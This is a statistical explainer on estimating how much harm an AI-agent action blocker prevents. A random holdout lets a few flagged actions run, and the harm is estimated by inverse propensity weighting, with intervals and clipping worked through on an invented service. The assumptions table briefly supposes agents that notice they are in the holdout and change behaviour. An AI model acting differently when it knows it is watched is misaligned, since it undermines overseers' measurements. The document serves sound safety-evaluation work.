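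Investigating every blocked action would take a lot of work, but the operator can investigate a random tenth of them, about 673 a month, in the same way as the passed ones, counting each sampled action ten times as much. The operator must also record this second sampling probability. *PINSIEVE* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a content-review system at Pinterest that stores with each label whether it came from routine review or a random audit, and the probability of the audit.

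Some outcomes will be missing, for example because a customer deleted the logs. Agarwal and colleagues record zero when no response arrives in time, which is reasonable for clicks but not for harm. Suppose 50 of the 250 passed borderline actions have no recorded outcome, and 10 of the 25 harmful ones are among them. Treating missing outcomes as harmless gives an estimate of 300 harmful borderline actions, instead of the 500 that complete outcomes would give. Assuming that the missing cases resemble the rest gives 375. Without any assumption about them, the estimate could be anywhere from 300 to 1,300. The record therefore needs a separate value for "unknown", and keeping the number of unknowns small is worth some effort.

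### Grading errors are weighted up too

If a grader wrongly marks a passed action as harmful, the estimate counts the mistake $1/e$ times. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, analyze this problem in another Pinterest system, which weights up a daily random sample. If the true harm rate is $\theta$, the grader catches a share $r$ of real harms and wrongly marks a share $f$ of harmless cases, the measured rate is on average

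$$r\theta + f(1-\theta).$$

In the invented service, 7 of the 7,000 flagged actions would do severe harm, a rate of 0.1%. A grader who catches all 7 but marks 1% of the other actions as severe produces an estimate of about 77, which is 11 times too high. This takes fewer than three mistakes a month in the holdout. The same 1% error rate matters much less for ordinary harm. If 1,400 of the flagged actions are harmful, a grader who catches 90% of them and wrongly marks 1% of the harmless ones produces an estimate of 1,316, which is only 6% too low.

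An error rate of 1% may be optimistic for an automated grader. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent-safety monitors were raised on safe runs. These figures are shares of alarms, so they can't be compared directly with $f$, but they are a good reason not to treat a monitor's alarm as proof of harm.

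An operator who knows $r$ and $f$ can remove the bias by subtracting $f$ from the measured rate and dividing the result by $r - f$. Dobi and colleagues estimate both from a random subsample that people check. They draw it in the same way as the main sample because a grader's mistakes may be more common in cases with large weights. But when harm is rare, the correction needs a very precise estimate of $f$. Measuring an $f$ of 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 38,000 harmless cases, which is more than five months of flagged actions, and even that margin is as large as the severe-harm rate.

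Rechecking every case graded as severe is much less work for experts, since the holdout produces only about three a month. They should do the same for the blocked actions under follow-up. These rechecks don't find harms that the grader missed, though, and there can be many of those. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge in live use that caught only about a fifth of defects, and a count of zero from a judge like that is very weak evidence about the true rate. Experts should therefore also check a random sample of the cases graded harmless.

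### Checking the recorded probabilities

If the records are correct, the share of actions that pass in each band of $e$ should be close to $e$. The sum of $1/e$ over all passed actions should also be close to the number flagged, a relationship that *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) uses in a similar form to check advertising logs. For the invented service, chance alone would keep the monthly figures within these ranges about 95% of the time:

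| Check | Expected | Usual range |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline actions passed, of 5,000 | 250 | 220 to 280 |
| Clear actions passed, of 2,000 | 20 | 11 to 29 |
| Sum of $1/e$ over passed actions | 7,000 | 5,900 to 8,100 |

If the log wrongly listed 100 user-approved borderline actions as passed, the first count would rise to about 350, which would expose the fault. The sum would rise to about 9,000, which is also outside its range but by much less. Small faults among the clear actions could take several months to detect.

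A wrong $e$ can satisfy the last check. *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample* (2018) points out that this happens when every unit is assigned the overall sampling rate. If the operator lost the real probabilities and used 270/7,000 for every action, the sum would be exactly 7,000, but the estimate of ordinary harm would be about 880, as with the pooled holdout. Comparing pass rates across bands of the blocker's score would reveal the mistake, because the true rates are 5% in one group and 1% in the other.

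Saco warns that such checks can catch serious logging faults but can't certify that the logging is correct. If the random numbers come from a stored key, the operator can also recompute every draw and compare it with the decision in the log. A single mismatch reveals a fault. The operator can test most of this before any flagged action runs. For a few weeks, the system can make and record the draws while the blocker continues to refuse every flagged action, so a mistake in the code would only cause a delay.

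## Computing the estimate by inverse propensity weighting

Once the operator has the recorded probabilities and the outcomes, the estimate takes one line of arithmetic. Let $D_i$ be 1 if flagged action $i$ passed and 0 if the blocker refused it. The estimated harm if all $n$ flagged actions had run is

$$\hat{T} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{D_i \, Y_i(1)}{e_i}.$$

Blocked actions have $D_i = 0$, so the sum uses only the results of the passed actions. If the operator makes one draw per task, $i$ stands for a task.

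The estimate is unbiased, which means that it is right on average over all the ways the draw could have turned out. To prove this, treat the harm each action would do as fixed, so that only the draw is random. Action $i$ passes with probability $e_i$, so the average value of $D_i$ is $e_i$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{T}] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbb{E}[D_i] \, Y_i(1)}{e_i} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e_i \, Y_i(1)}{e_i} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i(1).$$

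The $e_i$ cancel only if they are known and above zero. The proof needs no theory of which actions are harmful or why.

Horvitz and Thompson (1952) introduced this estimator in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* for surveys that select some units with a higher probability than others. Zhao (2026), in *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference*, traces the idea that units with a lower chance of selection should count more to a 1943 paper by Hansen and Hurwitz. The 1943 estimator was for samples that can include the same unit twice, whereas a flagged action can pass only once.

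Companies use the same weights. At Pinterest, Gao and colleagues weight each audited item by one over its audit probability to estimate how many low-quality items their model wrongly passes. At Netflix, Kong and colleagues used weighted estimates to compare three new models for choosing artwork, then tested all three on live traffic. Only the model with the best estimates overall produced a significant improvement. This is encouraging, but three models are too few to show how reliable such estimates are.

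An unbiased estimate can be far from the truth in any one month. Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling* illustrates this with three farms whose wheat output totals 42. The estimate ranges from about 17 to 55, depending on which farms are in the sample. The average of the possible estimates, weighted by how likely each sample is, is exactly 42, even though no single sample gives that figure.

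### The estimate for the blocker as deployed

$\hat{T}$ estimates the gross total. To estimate what the blocker prevented while the holdout was running, the operator changes the weights and subtracts the harm that followed blocks:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{dep}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i \, \frac{1-e_i}{e_i} \, Y_i(1) \; - \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1-D_i) \, Y_i(0).$$

When $e$ is 5%, a borderline action that is let through represents 20 flagged actions on average, itself and 19 that were blocked. Its weight, $(1-e)/e$, is therefore 19. *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky, 2014) lists the same weights, $(1-e)/e$ for treated units and 1 for untreated units, for estimating a treatment's effect on the people who did not receive it. Here the treatment is being allowed to run, and the blocked actions are the untreated units.

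In an average month, the invented service gives these figures:

| | Borderline | Clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed actions | 250 | 20 | 270 |
| Passed actions that did ordinary harm | 25 | 9 | 34 |
| Weight $1/e$ | 20 | 100 | |
| Estimated harms if all flagged actions ran | 500 | 900 | 1,400 |
| Weight $(1-e)/e$ | 19 | 99 | |
| Estimated harms if the blocked actions had run | 475 | 891 | 1,366 |

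The two totals differ by 34, the number of harms that passed actions caused. Suppose the operator also finds 200 harms after blocks, close to the average of about 190 that the invented rates of harm after refusals would give. The blocker as deployed then prevented an estimated 1,366 − 200 = 1,166 ordinary harms.

To compare full blocking with no blocker, the operator also has to weight the blocked actions, by $1/(1-e)$. Since nearly all flagged actions are blocked, these weights are close to one: 1.05 for borderline actions and 1.01 for clear ones. The 200 harms become between 202 and 211, depending on which group they came from, and the estimate is about 1,190 to 1,198.

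The unweighted estimate of about 880 is too low because clear actions make up 29% of the flagged actions but only 7% of the holdout, so the pooled harm rate mostly reflects the borderline group.

### The standard error

$D_i$ has variance $e_i(1-e_i)$, and the estimate multiplies it by $Y_i(1)/e_i$. If the draws are independent, the variances add up to

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{T}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i(1)^2 \, \frac{1-e_i}{e_i}.$$

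Each harmful borderline action adds 19 to the variance, and each harmful clear one adds 99. The 500 borderline actions therefore add 9,500 and the 900 clear ones add 89,100, for a total of 98,600. The standard error is the square root of this total, 314. The clear group accounts for 90% of the variance but only 64% of the harm.

The reason is that the clear group's estimate depends on about nine harmful actions, each counted 100 times. In about three months out of four, between 6 and 12 such actions will pass. With the borderline count at 25, the total estimate is 1,100 if 6 pass and 1,700 if 12 do, even though the blocker and the agents have not changed.

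The operator cannot calculate this variance directly, because it includes the harm that blocked actions would have done. But it is a total over flagged actions, just like the harm itself, so the same weighting works again:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat{T}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i \, Y_i(1)^2 \, \frac{1-e_i}{e_i^2}.$$

Each harmful borderline action that passed adds 380 to the estimated variance, and each harmful clear one adds 9,900. With 25 borderline and 9 clear actions, the estimated variance is again 98,600. If only 6 harmful clear actions pass instead of 9, the estimated standard error falls to 262, and if 12 pass, it rises to 358. Low estimates therefore tend to look more precise than high ones, which is a problem for intervals built from them.

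The standard error of 314 also applies to the 1,366 and the 1,166, if the question is how much harm the blocker prevented that month. The operator gets both figures by subtracting harms that were counted exactly, so all the uncertainty comes from the 1,400. Investigating only a random tenth of the blocked actions avoids nine tenths of the work and raises the standard error only slightly, to about 317.

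Because the variance formula squares $Y$, an estimate of total repair costs can be much less precise than an estimate of the number of harms. Suppose one of the 900 harmful clear actions would cost as much to repair as 100 ordinary harms. That action alone would contribute 990,000 to the variance, ten times as much as everything else together, and would raise the standard error from 314 to about 1,043. An action like this would be blocked in 99 months out of 100, and in those months it would affect neither the estimate nor its estimated standard error.

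None of these figures covers changes from one month to the next. The 314 measures only the variation from randomly choosing which of these 7,000 actions to let through, so an operator who uses the estimate as a forecast must also account for agents proposing different actions next month.

### Dividing by the summed weights

If more actions than usual happen to pass, the estimate will tend to be too high. The self-normalized estimator, also called the Hájek estimator, corrects for this by dividing by the sum of the weights:

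$$\hat{T}_{\text{SN}} = n \, \frac{\sum_i D_i \, Y_i(1) / e_i}{\sum_i D_i / e_i}.$$

In an average month, the weights add up to 7,000, and the two estimators give the same result. If 25 clear actions pass instead of 20, and 11 of them do harm, the plain estimate is 1,600. The weights then add up to 7,500, so the self-normalized estimate is 1,600 × 7,000/7,500, or about 1,493.

This correction can be very large. *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (Khan and Ugander, 2021) gives an example with ten units that all have the value 1. Nine have a 1 in 2 chance of selection, and the tenth has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If the sample includes the tenth unit and four others, the plain estimate of the average is about 10,000. The self-normalized estimate is exactly 1, because the tenth unit's large weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

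With rare harm, the correction does almost nothing. Khan and Ugander derive a large-sample variance for both estimators. For a total, the self-normalized version is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{T}_{\text{SN}}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( Y_i(1) - \mu \right)^2 \frac{1-e_i}{e_i},$$

where $\mu$ is the average harm per flagged action. The only change from the plain formula is the subtraction of $\mu$. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, show that self-normalizing is equivalent, in large samples, to subtracting the average outcome before weighting and adding it back afterwards. When the average is close to zero, there is almost nothing to subtract.

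For ordinary harm, $\mu$ is 0.2, and self-normalizing lowers the standard error from 314 to 266. For the 7 severe harms, $\mu$ is 0.001, and self-normalizing changes the standard error by less than 0.1%, whichever group those 7 actions belong to. The uncertainty in a severe-harm estimate comes from whether any of the 7 happened to pass, which is only weakly related to the total number of passed actions.

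Published comparisons are consistent with this. In the advertising data of *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, about one ad in 200 gets a click. For a policy that chose products at random for single-product banners, the plain estimate was 48.0 clicks per 10,000 ads, with a 99% margin of ±6.3. The self-normalized estimate was 48.8, so the choice of estimator hardly mattered. In simulations with more common outcomes, *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) reports that self-normalizing reduced the error in one setting, made no real difference in another and slightly increased the error in a third.

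Other ways of using the weights do somewhat better for ordinary harm:

| Method | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|
| Plain weighting | 314 |
| Dividing by the summed weights | 266 |
| Subtracting the best single baseline | 256 |
| Dividing by the summed weights in each group separately | 240 |

Jeunen and Gupta prove that the best single baseline does at least as well as self-normalizing in large samples. In this example, that baseline is about 0.34 instead of 0.2, but the operator would have to estimate it from the data, and the gain is small. Dividing within each group is simpler and better. This applies each group's observed harm rate to all of its flagged actions, which gives 5,000 × 25/250 plus 2,000 × 9/20. A harm model extends this method by predicting harm for each action instead of each group.

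Self-normalizing also keeps the estimated number of harms from exceeding the number of flagged actions. If a category has 100 flagged actions, each with a 1% chance of being let through, and two harmful ones pass, the plain estimate is 200 harms. Self-normalizing cancels any error that multiplies every $e$ by the same factor, too. If both groups actually passed at twice their recorded probabilities, the plain estimate would average 2,800 and the self-normalized one would stay near 1,400.

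However, that cancellation can hide a logging fault, so the operator should still compare the summed weights with the number of flagged actions. The category of 100 actions also has a 37% chance that none are let through in a given month, which leaves the self-normalized estimate undefined. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* describes a more general failure when a few rare observations have very large weights. Most samples miss those observations, so the summed weights are too low, and dividing by them distorts the estimate.

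For the invented service, it makes sense to normalize within each group when estimating ordinary harm, but to use plain weighting for severe harm, because normalizing there adds a small bias with no benefit to offset it.

### What the estimate assumes

The table below shows what happens to the plain estimate of ordinary harm when each assumption fails. All the failures are invented, and the true total is 1,400 unless the table gives another figure.

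| Assumption | Example of a failure | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded $e$ is the true chance of passing | Clear actions pass at 2%, but the log says 1% | 2,300 |
| Every $e$ is above zero | Clear actions never pass | 500 |
| Only the draw decides which actions run | An engineer cancels a third of the harmful clear actions that pass | 1,100 |
| Passed actions do what they would do without a blocker | Agents notice that they are in the holdout and avoid a fifth of the harm | 1,120 |
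| Graders record harm correctly | Graders miss a tenth of the harm | 1,260 |
| One action's draw does not change another's harm | Ten harmful clear actions would all delete the same table | About 1,400 (true total 1,391) |
| Draws are independent | Harmful actions come in threes that share a draw | 1,400, but with a standard error of 544 |

The net figure of 1,166 also requires the operator to find harm after blocks as reliably as harm after passes.

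Li, Chen and colleagues (2014) warn in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* that errors in $e$ matter most where $e$ is small. In the table, an error of one percentage point doubles the clear group's estimate from 900 to 1,800. The same error would raise the borderline group's estimate only from 500 to 600, if actions passed at 6% instead of the recorded 5%.

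The requirement that every $e$ be above zero is called support. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, show that without it, the estimate is too low by exactly the harm that the excluded actions would have done. More data doesn't reduce this bias. Excluding actions also makes the estimate look more precise. If clear actions never pass, the standard error drops from 314 to 97, while the average estimate is 900 too low. Self-normalizing over the whole set would raise that average from 500 to about 700, by treating the clear actions as no more harmful than the borderline ones. The operator can still detect the gap, because the weights would sum to about 5,000 when 7,000 actions were flagged.

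Whether the draws are independent affects only the standard error, because the proof that the estimate is unbiased uses only each action's own probability. If three harmful actions share a draw, they all pass or none do, and the variance is three times as large as with separate draws. Treating each task as one unit when computing the standard error accounts for this.

When one action's draw changes another's harm, weighting can still work if the operator knows which actions interact. Zhao describes a version for experiments on social networks that divides each outcome by the probability of the whole combination of assignments that produced it. For the three-step data leak with separate draws, each completed leak would count 8,000 times. The estimate would be unbiased but would be zero in most months.

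## Why small pass-through probabilities make the estimate unstable

Lowering the pass-through probability reduces the harm that the holdout causes, but it also makes the estimate less precise. If every flagged action had the same $e$, the variance of the estimate of 1,400 ordinary harms would be $1{,}400 \times (1-e)/e$:

| $e$ | Weight of each passed action | Harmful actions that pass, on average | Standard error | Share of the true total |
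|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 140 | 112 | 8% |
| 1% | 100 | 14 | 372 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.4 | 1,183 | 84% |

When $e$ is small, the standard error as a share of the total is roughly one over the square root of the number of harmful actions that pass. Cutting $e$ by a factor of ten therefore avoids nine tenths of the holdout's harm but makes the error about 3.2 times as large. A service with ten times as many harmful actions could use 0.1% and still have an error of 27%. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) similarly warns that when auditing agents from existing logs, large weights can make the estimate imprecise if the behavior of interest is common but the logs contain little of it.

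### Right on average, wrong in most months

The standard error also becomes a poor guide to the estimates the operator will see. At a pass-through probability of 0.1%, the estimate of ordinary harm can only be a multiple of 1,000. It is 0 in 25% of months, 1,000 in 35%, 2,000 in 24% and 3,000 or more in the rest, so it is too low 59% of the time.

The estimate is even less stable for severe harm. If each of the 7 severe actions has a 1% chance of passing, none pass in 93% of months ($0.99^7$), and the estimate is zero. In 6.6% of months one passes and the estimate is 100, and in the remaining 0.2% it is 200 or more. These estimates average exactly 7, but the standard error of 26 doesn't describe any single month well, because the estimate is usually 7 too low and occasionally at least 93 too high.

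The errors are lopsided like this because the estimate is unbiased and cannot go below zero. It can be at most 7 too low, but a single harmful action let through makes it at least 93 too high. For the errors to cancel on average, low estimates have to be about 13 times as common as high ones. Most monthly reports would therefore understate severe harm, and a few would overstate it by far more. Collecting data for longer helps only slowly. The true total for a year is 84, but the estimate is 0 in 43% of years, 100 in 36% and 200 or more in 21%.

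Small pass-through probabilities can also mislead an operator who compares two kinds of flagged action. *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* (Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) shows that choosing between two policies by their weighted estimates can favor the worse one more often than not. Suppose one kind of flagged action includes 7 severe actions a month that pass at 1%, and another includes 3 that pass at 5%. Both estimates are zero in 80% of months. The second kind has the higher estimate in 13% of months, and the first kind has it in only 7%, although the first would do more than twice as much severe harm. An operator who acted on the first month in which the estimates differed would be wrong about two times out of three.

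### Stripe's jumping metrics

Stripe began letting some suspicious payments through because of a problem with its fraud model, which Manapat described in 2018. A model retrained after a year, with the same features and method, performed much worse than the original. The original had been blocking the fraud it recognized, so those payments were missing from the data used to train the new one. Manapat does not think fraudsters adapting was the main reason for the decline.

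Under its first policy, Stripe let through 5% of the payments it would otherwise have blocked, regardless of their score. Manapat illustrates this with made-up figures. Of a million payments, 100,000 score above the blocking threshold of 50, and 5,000 of those go through. If 4,000 of the 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent, the model's precision (the share of its blocks that are correct) is 80%, and an estimated 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below the threshold, so the model catches about 89% of all fraud.

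A uniform 5% pass-through rate lets through the same share of almost certainly fraudulent payments as of doubtful ones. Manapat imagines a risk team that deliberately allows $10,000 of fraud a month, and argues for spending most of that budget near the blocking threshold, where the model is least certain. Stripe therefore switched to a pass-through rate that fell as the fraud score rose, letting through many payments just above 50, fewer at 60 and 80, and perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at 100.

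Stripe then tracked precision and the share of fraud caught over a rolling 90-day window, and both figures varied widely. A payment let through with a probability of one in 10,000 has a weight of 10,000, so a single such payment moved both metrics when it entered the window and again when it left. In Manapat's made-up example, one legitimate payment with that weight would lower the estimated precision from 80% to 73%. The estimate would recover 90 days later only because the payment had left the window.

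The same pattern would appear in an agent service's estimates of severe harm. If the true figure stayed at 7 a month and the pass-through probability were 1%, the 90-day average would be zero about 81% of the time. When a severe action passed, the average would jump to 33 a month, stay there for 90 days and drop back to zero. Somebody reading the chart would probably look for a change in the agents or the blocker. A longer window would make the jumps smaller, but it would also mix results from more versions of the agents and the blocker.

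Manapat advises thinking carefully about the shape of the curve and checking that there is enough data to support it. But more data may not stop the jumps if the weights are extreme enough. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) gives an example where the weights have infinite variance and plain weighted estimates still make big jumps after 100,000 draws.

### Why the usual error bars fail

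The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. It assumes that errors are roughly normally distributed and that the data give a good estimate of the standard error. Both assumptions are doubtful when the blocker lets through only a few harmful actions, each with a large weight.

For ordinary harm in the invented service, with $e$ back at 5% and 1%, the interval does fairly well, containing the true value of 1,400 in about 93% of months. When it misses, it is usually too low, because low estimates come with small standard errors. The whole interval is below 1,400 in about 6% of months and above it in less than 1%.

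A nominal 95% interval for severe harm contains the truth in only 7% of months, because when no severe action passes, the estimate and its estimated standard error are both zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0. Such intervals can be unreliable even for much more common outcomes. *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (Bayer, Fay and Graubard, 2022) cites simulations of disease surveys in which 95% normal intervals contained the truth less than 85% of the time when under 2% of people had the disease. The severe-harm rate here is 0.1%.

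A zero-width interval at least looks suspicious, so a bad estimate is more dangerous when the data seem plentiful. The sample may contain many events with moderate weights but none of the rare ones with huge weights that account for most of the total. The estimate is then far too low, while the sample variance looks fine. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) describes this problem in simulations of rare events.

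Suppose the operator cut $e$ for clear actions from 1% to 0.1%. In 41% of months, no harmful clear action would pass. In those months, the estimate would come entirely from the 25 or so harmful borderline actions that passed, and would be about 500, with an interval from about 310 to 690. The operator couldn't tell from the observed harms that the true total was 1,400 or that the true standard error was 953.

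Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that weighted estimates have a threshold sample size, which depends on how much the sampled cases differ from the ones of interest. With a sample well below that size, the estimate can be almost certain to be too low. They also warn against using the sample variance to judge whether the sample is large enough. Large fluctuations don't prove that an estimate is bad. The computer scientist Donald Knuth's weighted count of paths through a grid fluctuated hugely as it ran but was surprisingly accurate when checked against an exact computation.

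Manapat suggests the bootstrap for error bars. This draws a new sample of the same size from the recorded cases, with replacement, recalculates the estimate, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times to see how much the result varies. Its reliability depends on the number of severe harms in the holdout, whereas Manapat judges it by the number of rows, saying that it makes little sense with four but should work well with tens of millions. If the holdout contains no severe harm, neither does any resample, and the interval runs from 0 to 0 however many harmless rows there are. If it contains one, the resamples contain it zero, one, two or three times, and the interval is about 0 to 300. The bootstrap interval therefore contains the truth in the same 7% of months as the normal interval.

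Ma and Wang (2019), in *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting*, study the more extreme case where probabilities can be arbitrarily close to zero. If enough of them are near zero, the estimate has infinite variance and a lopsided distribution even in very large samples, and the ordinary bootstrap fails. Ma and Wang replace the bootstrap with subsampling, which recalculates the estimate on many smaller samples. A blocker with a minimum $e$ of 1% has finite variance, so the distribution of its estimate eventually becomes close to normal. For severe harm this could take decades, since even 30 severe passes would take about 36 years to collect. Subsampling also can't account for severe harms that are missing from the data.

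### Intervals for a small number of weighted harms

Within a group that shares one value of $e$, every passed action has the same weight, so the operator can use an ordinary confidence interval for a proportion. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which Bayer and colleagues also build on, uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. If 9 of 20 passed clear actions do harm, the interval for the harm rate runs from 23% to 68%, or about 460 to 1,370 of the 2,000 clear actions. If 25 of 250 passed borderline actions do harm, it runs from about 330 to 720 of the 5,000 borderline actions. Even if none of the passed actions do harm, the upper limit is above zero.

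Adding the lower limits and the upper limits of the two groups' intervals gives a combined interval of 790 to 2,090. If each group's interval contains its true value 95% of the time, the combined interval is guaranteed to contain the true total only 90% of the time, although the actual figure will usually be higher. Using a 97.5% interval for each group raises the guarantee to 95%.

Adding up the counts from different months and calculating a single interval is safer than averaging the months' separate intervals. *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution* (2025) tests a standard weighted average on counts of random events and finds that the combined interval contains the true value less often than it should, even when the separate intervals are conservative. This can happen because lower estimates get more weight. If two months give estimates of 1,100 and 1,700, with estimated standard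 errors of 262 and 358, their simple average is 1,400, but weighting each by one over its estimated variance gives 1,310.

For a total across groups with different weights, the best-tested choice seems to be a method that Fay and Feuer developed for age-adjusted death rates. Those rates give deaths in different age groups different weights, just as the holdout does with harms in different bands of $e$. The method needs the estimate $\hat T$, the sum of squared weights $v$ over the harmful passes, and the largest weight $w_{\max}$ that any harmful pass could have had. The limits come from a gamma distribution, which cannot go below zero and has a long upper tail:

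- The lower limit is the 2.5% point of a gamma distribution with mean $\hat T$ and variance $v$.
- The upper limit is the 97.5% point of one with mean $\hat T + w_{\max}$ and variance $v + w_{\max}^2$.

The upper limit effectively allows for one more harm of the heaviest kind than the operator saw. In an average month, $\hat T$ is 1,400, $v$ is $25 \times 20^2 + 9 \times 100^2 = 100{,}000$, and $w_{\max}$ is 100.

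| Harmful passes | Estimate | Normal 95% interval | Gamma 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 borderline, 9 clear | 1,400 | 785 to 2,015 | 850 to 2,220 |
| 25 borderline, 4 clear | 900 | 466 to 1,334 | 516 to 1,534 |
| 1 severe, at 1% | 100 | −95 to 295 | 2.5 to 557 |

In the second row, an unlucky month, the gamma interval includes the true value of 1,400 but the normal interval does not. In the third row, the gamma interval is so wide that we can conclude little from it except that severe harm exists, but that width accurately reflects how little one event can show. Over many months, gamma intervals calculated this way would contain the true value of 7 more than 99% of the time.

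Talih, Anderson and Parker (2022), in *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals*, compared the Fay–Feuer interval with three narrower versions. In their simulations and in sparse data from US counties, only the Fay–Feuer interval contained the true value at least 95% of the time in every case, though nobody has proved that it always will. One of the narrower versions, by Tiwari and colleagues, adds the average group weight instead of the largest. For the invented service, it would lower the upper limit only from about 2,220 to 2,160, which doesn't seem worth the less reliable coverage.

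Talih and colleagues also report that the US National Center for Health Statistics was withholding or flagging death rates based on fewer than 20 deaths, and was considering a threshold of 10. The holdout's 34 ordinary harms are above both thresholds, but the 9 in the clear group are below both.

The gamma interval can be far too wide when the probability curve is steep. If another 50 flagged actions each have a one in 10,000 chance of passing, the largest weight becomes 10,000 and the upper limit rises from about 2,200 to about 38,000, even though those actions can add at most 50 harms. The operator should leave a group like this out of the calculation and add 50 to the upper limit instead.

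These calculations also assume that graders make no mistakes. Bayer and colleagues extend the gamma interval to surveys that use imperfect medical tests by combining it with separate uncertainty ranges for the test's rates of missed cases and false alarms. An operator who has measured the same two error rates for a grader could use their method directly.

### Checking the results as they arrive

An ordinary confidence interval is valid when the amount of data is chosen in advance. Operators will want to check the results every week and stop once the answer seems clear, but each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. If they recalculate a 95% interval after each of ten equal batches of data, the chance that at least one of the ten intervals misses the true value is about 19%, even when the normal approximation is exact.

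A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that are all correct together with probability 95%, however often anyone looks and whenever they stop. Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, construct one for weighted data by imagining a gambler who bets against a proposed value $v$ for the average harm per flagged action. The gambler starts with $1, and after $t$ actions has

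$$K_t(v) = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\left[1 + \lambda_i\left(\frac{D_i Y_i(1)}{e_i} - v\right)\right].$$

The size of each bet, $\lambda_i$, can depend on earlier results but not on the current one, and it must be small enough that the gambler never goes into debt. If $v$ is the true average, every bet is fair, so the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The operator can therefore reject any $v$ for which the gambler's wealth reaches $20, and the remaining values form the confidence sequence.

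Suppose the operator tests the claim that 20% of the clear group's actions are harmful. With $\lambda = 0.01$, each harmful pass multiplies the gambler's money by 1.998, and every other flagged action, passed or blocked, multiplies it by 0.998. If the claim is true, a harmful pass happens once in 500 actions, and the average multiplier is 1. The true share is 45%. With average results, the gambler has about $9 after one month and $89 after two, so the operator can reject the claim during the second month. With the exact interval, whose lower limit was 23%, the operator could reject it after one month. In this example, being able to check at any time requires a few more weeks of data.

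Karampatziakis and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 simulated data sets with weights of up to 100. Its coverage started above 95% and approached 95% as the data accumulated. They also used it to decide whether to replace one image classifier with a better one. They reached the right answer after 657 weighted observations without deploying the new classifier, whereas a live comparison needed 440 observations.

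Their method assumes that the probabilities stay fixed. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, let the probabilities change in response to earlier results, and their intervals do not require a known upper limit on the weights. They give the example of a trial in which most patients have a 1 in 5 chance of getting a new treatment but a small high-risk group has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Most weights are then about 5, so an interval based on the worst case of 1,000 would be needlessly wide. The width of their interval depends instead on how much the weighted results vary. They also cover the case where average harm drifts over time, which is likely when developers keep updating their agents.

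Outcomes must have a known maximum, which a yes-or-no record of harm always has but repair costs may not. The operator should also add actions in the order of their draws, each only after its follow-up window has closed. Harm can come to light on the second day, but an action counts as harmless only after the full 30 days, so adding results as soon as they are known would make the early estimates too high.

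### Capping the weights

Clipping replaces any weight above a chosen cap $c$ with $c$, and is a common way to stop a few observations from dominating the estimate. Gao and colleagues clip extreme weights in Pinterest's content reviews. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) is an early source for the idea, and is probably the advertising research that Manapat credits with inspiring Stripe's method. *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage* summarizes the usual argument that clipping adds some bias but can reduce the variance by enough to lower the total error.

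On average, the clipped estimate is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i(1)\,\min(1,\; c\,e_i),$$

so an action whose weight should be 100 counts for half as much under a cap of 50. The cap only ever lowers weights, and harm is never negative, so the result is too low on average whenever the cap affects any harmful action. The table shows several caps applied to the 1,400 ordinary harms, where total error is the square root of the squared bias plus the variance.

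| Cap | Average estimate | Standard error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,400 | 314 | 314 |
| 90 | 1,310 | 286 | 300 |
| 50 | 950 | 178 | 484 |
| 20 | 680 | 114 | 729 |

A cap of 50 nearly halves the standard error but leaves out 450 of the 900 clear harms. The typical estimate would be 950, with a normal 95% interval from about 600 to 1,300. This interval looks more precise than the unclipped one but excludes the true value.

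The best cap, about 90, reduces the total error by less than 5%. If the operator expects $k$ harmful passes in the group that the cap affects, the total error is lowest when those actions keep roughly $k/(k+1)$ of their full weight. Here $k$ is 9, so the best cap keeps about 90% of the weight. But $k$ depends on the number of harmful actions, which is what the operator is trying to estimate, and a cap based on a wrong guess can easily add more error than the best cap would remove.

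For severe harm, $k$ is 0.07, so the rule keeps about 7% of the weight. This is close to reporting zero every month, which would have a total error of 7, compared with 26 for the unbiased estimate. Minimizing total error is clearly the wrong aim for harms this rare, because it favors ignoring the severe-harm data over using the unbiased estimate.

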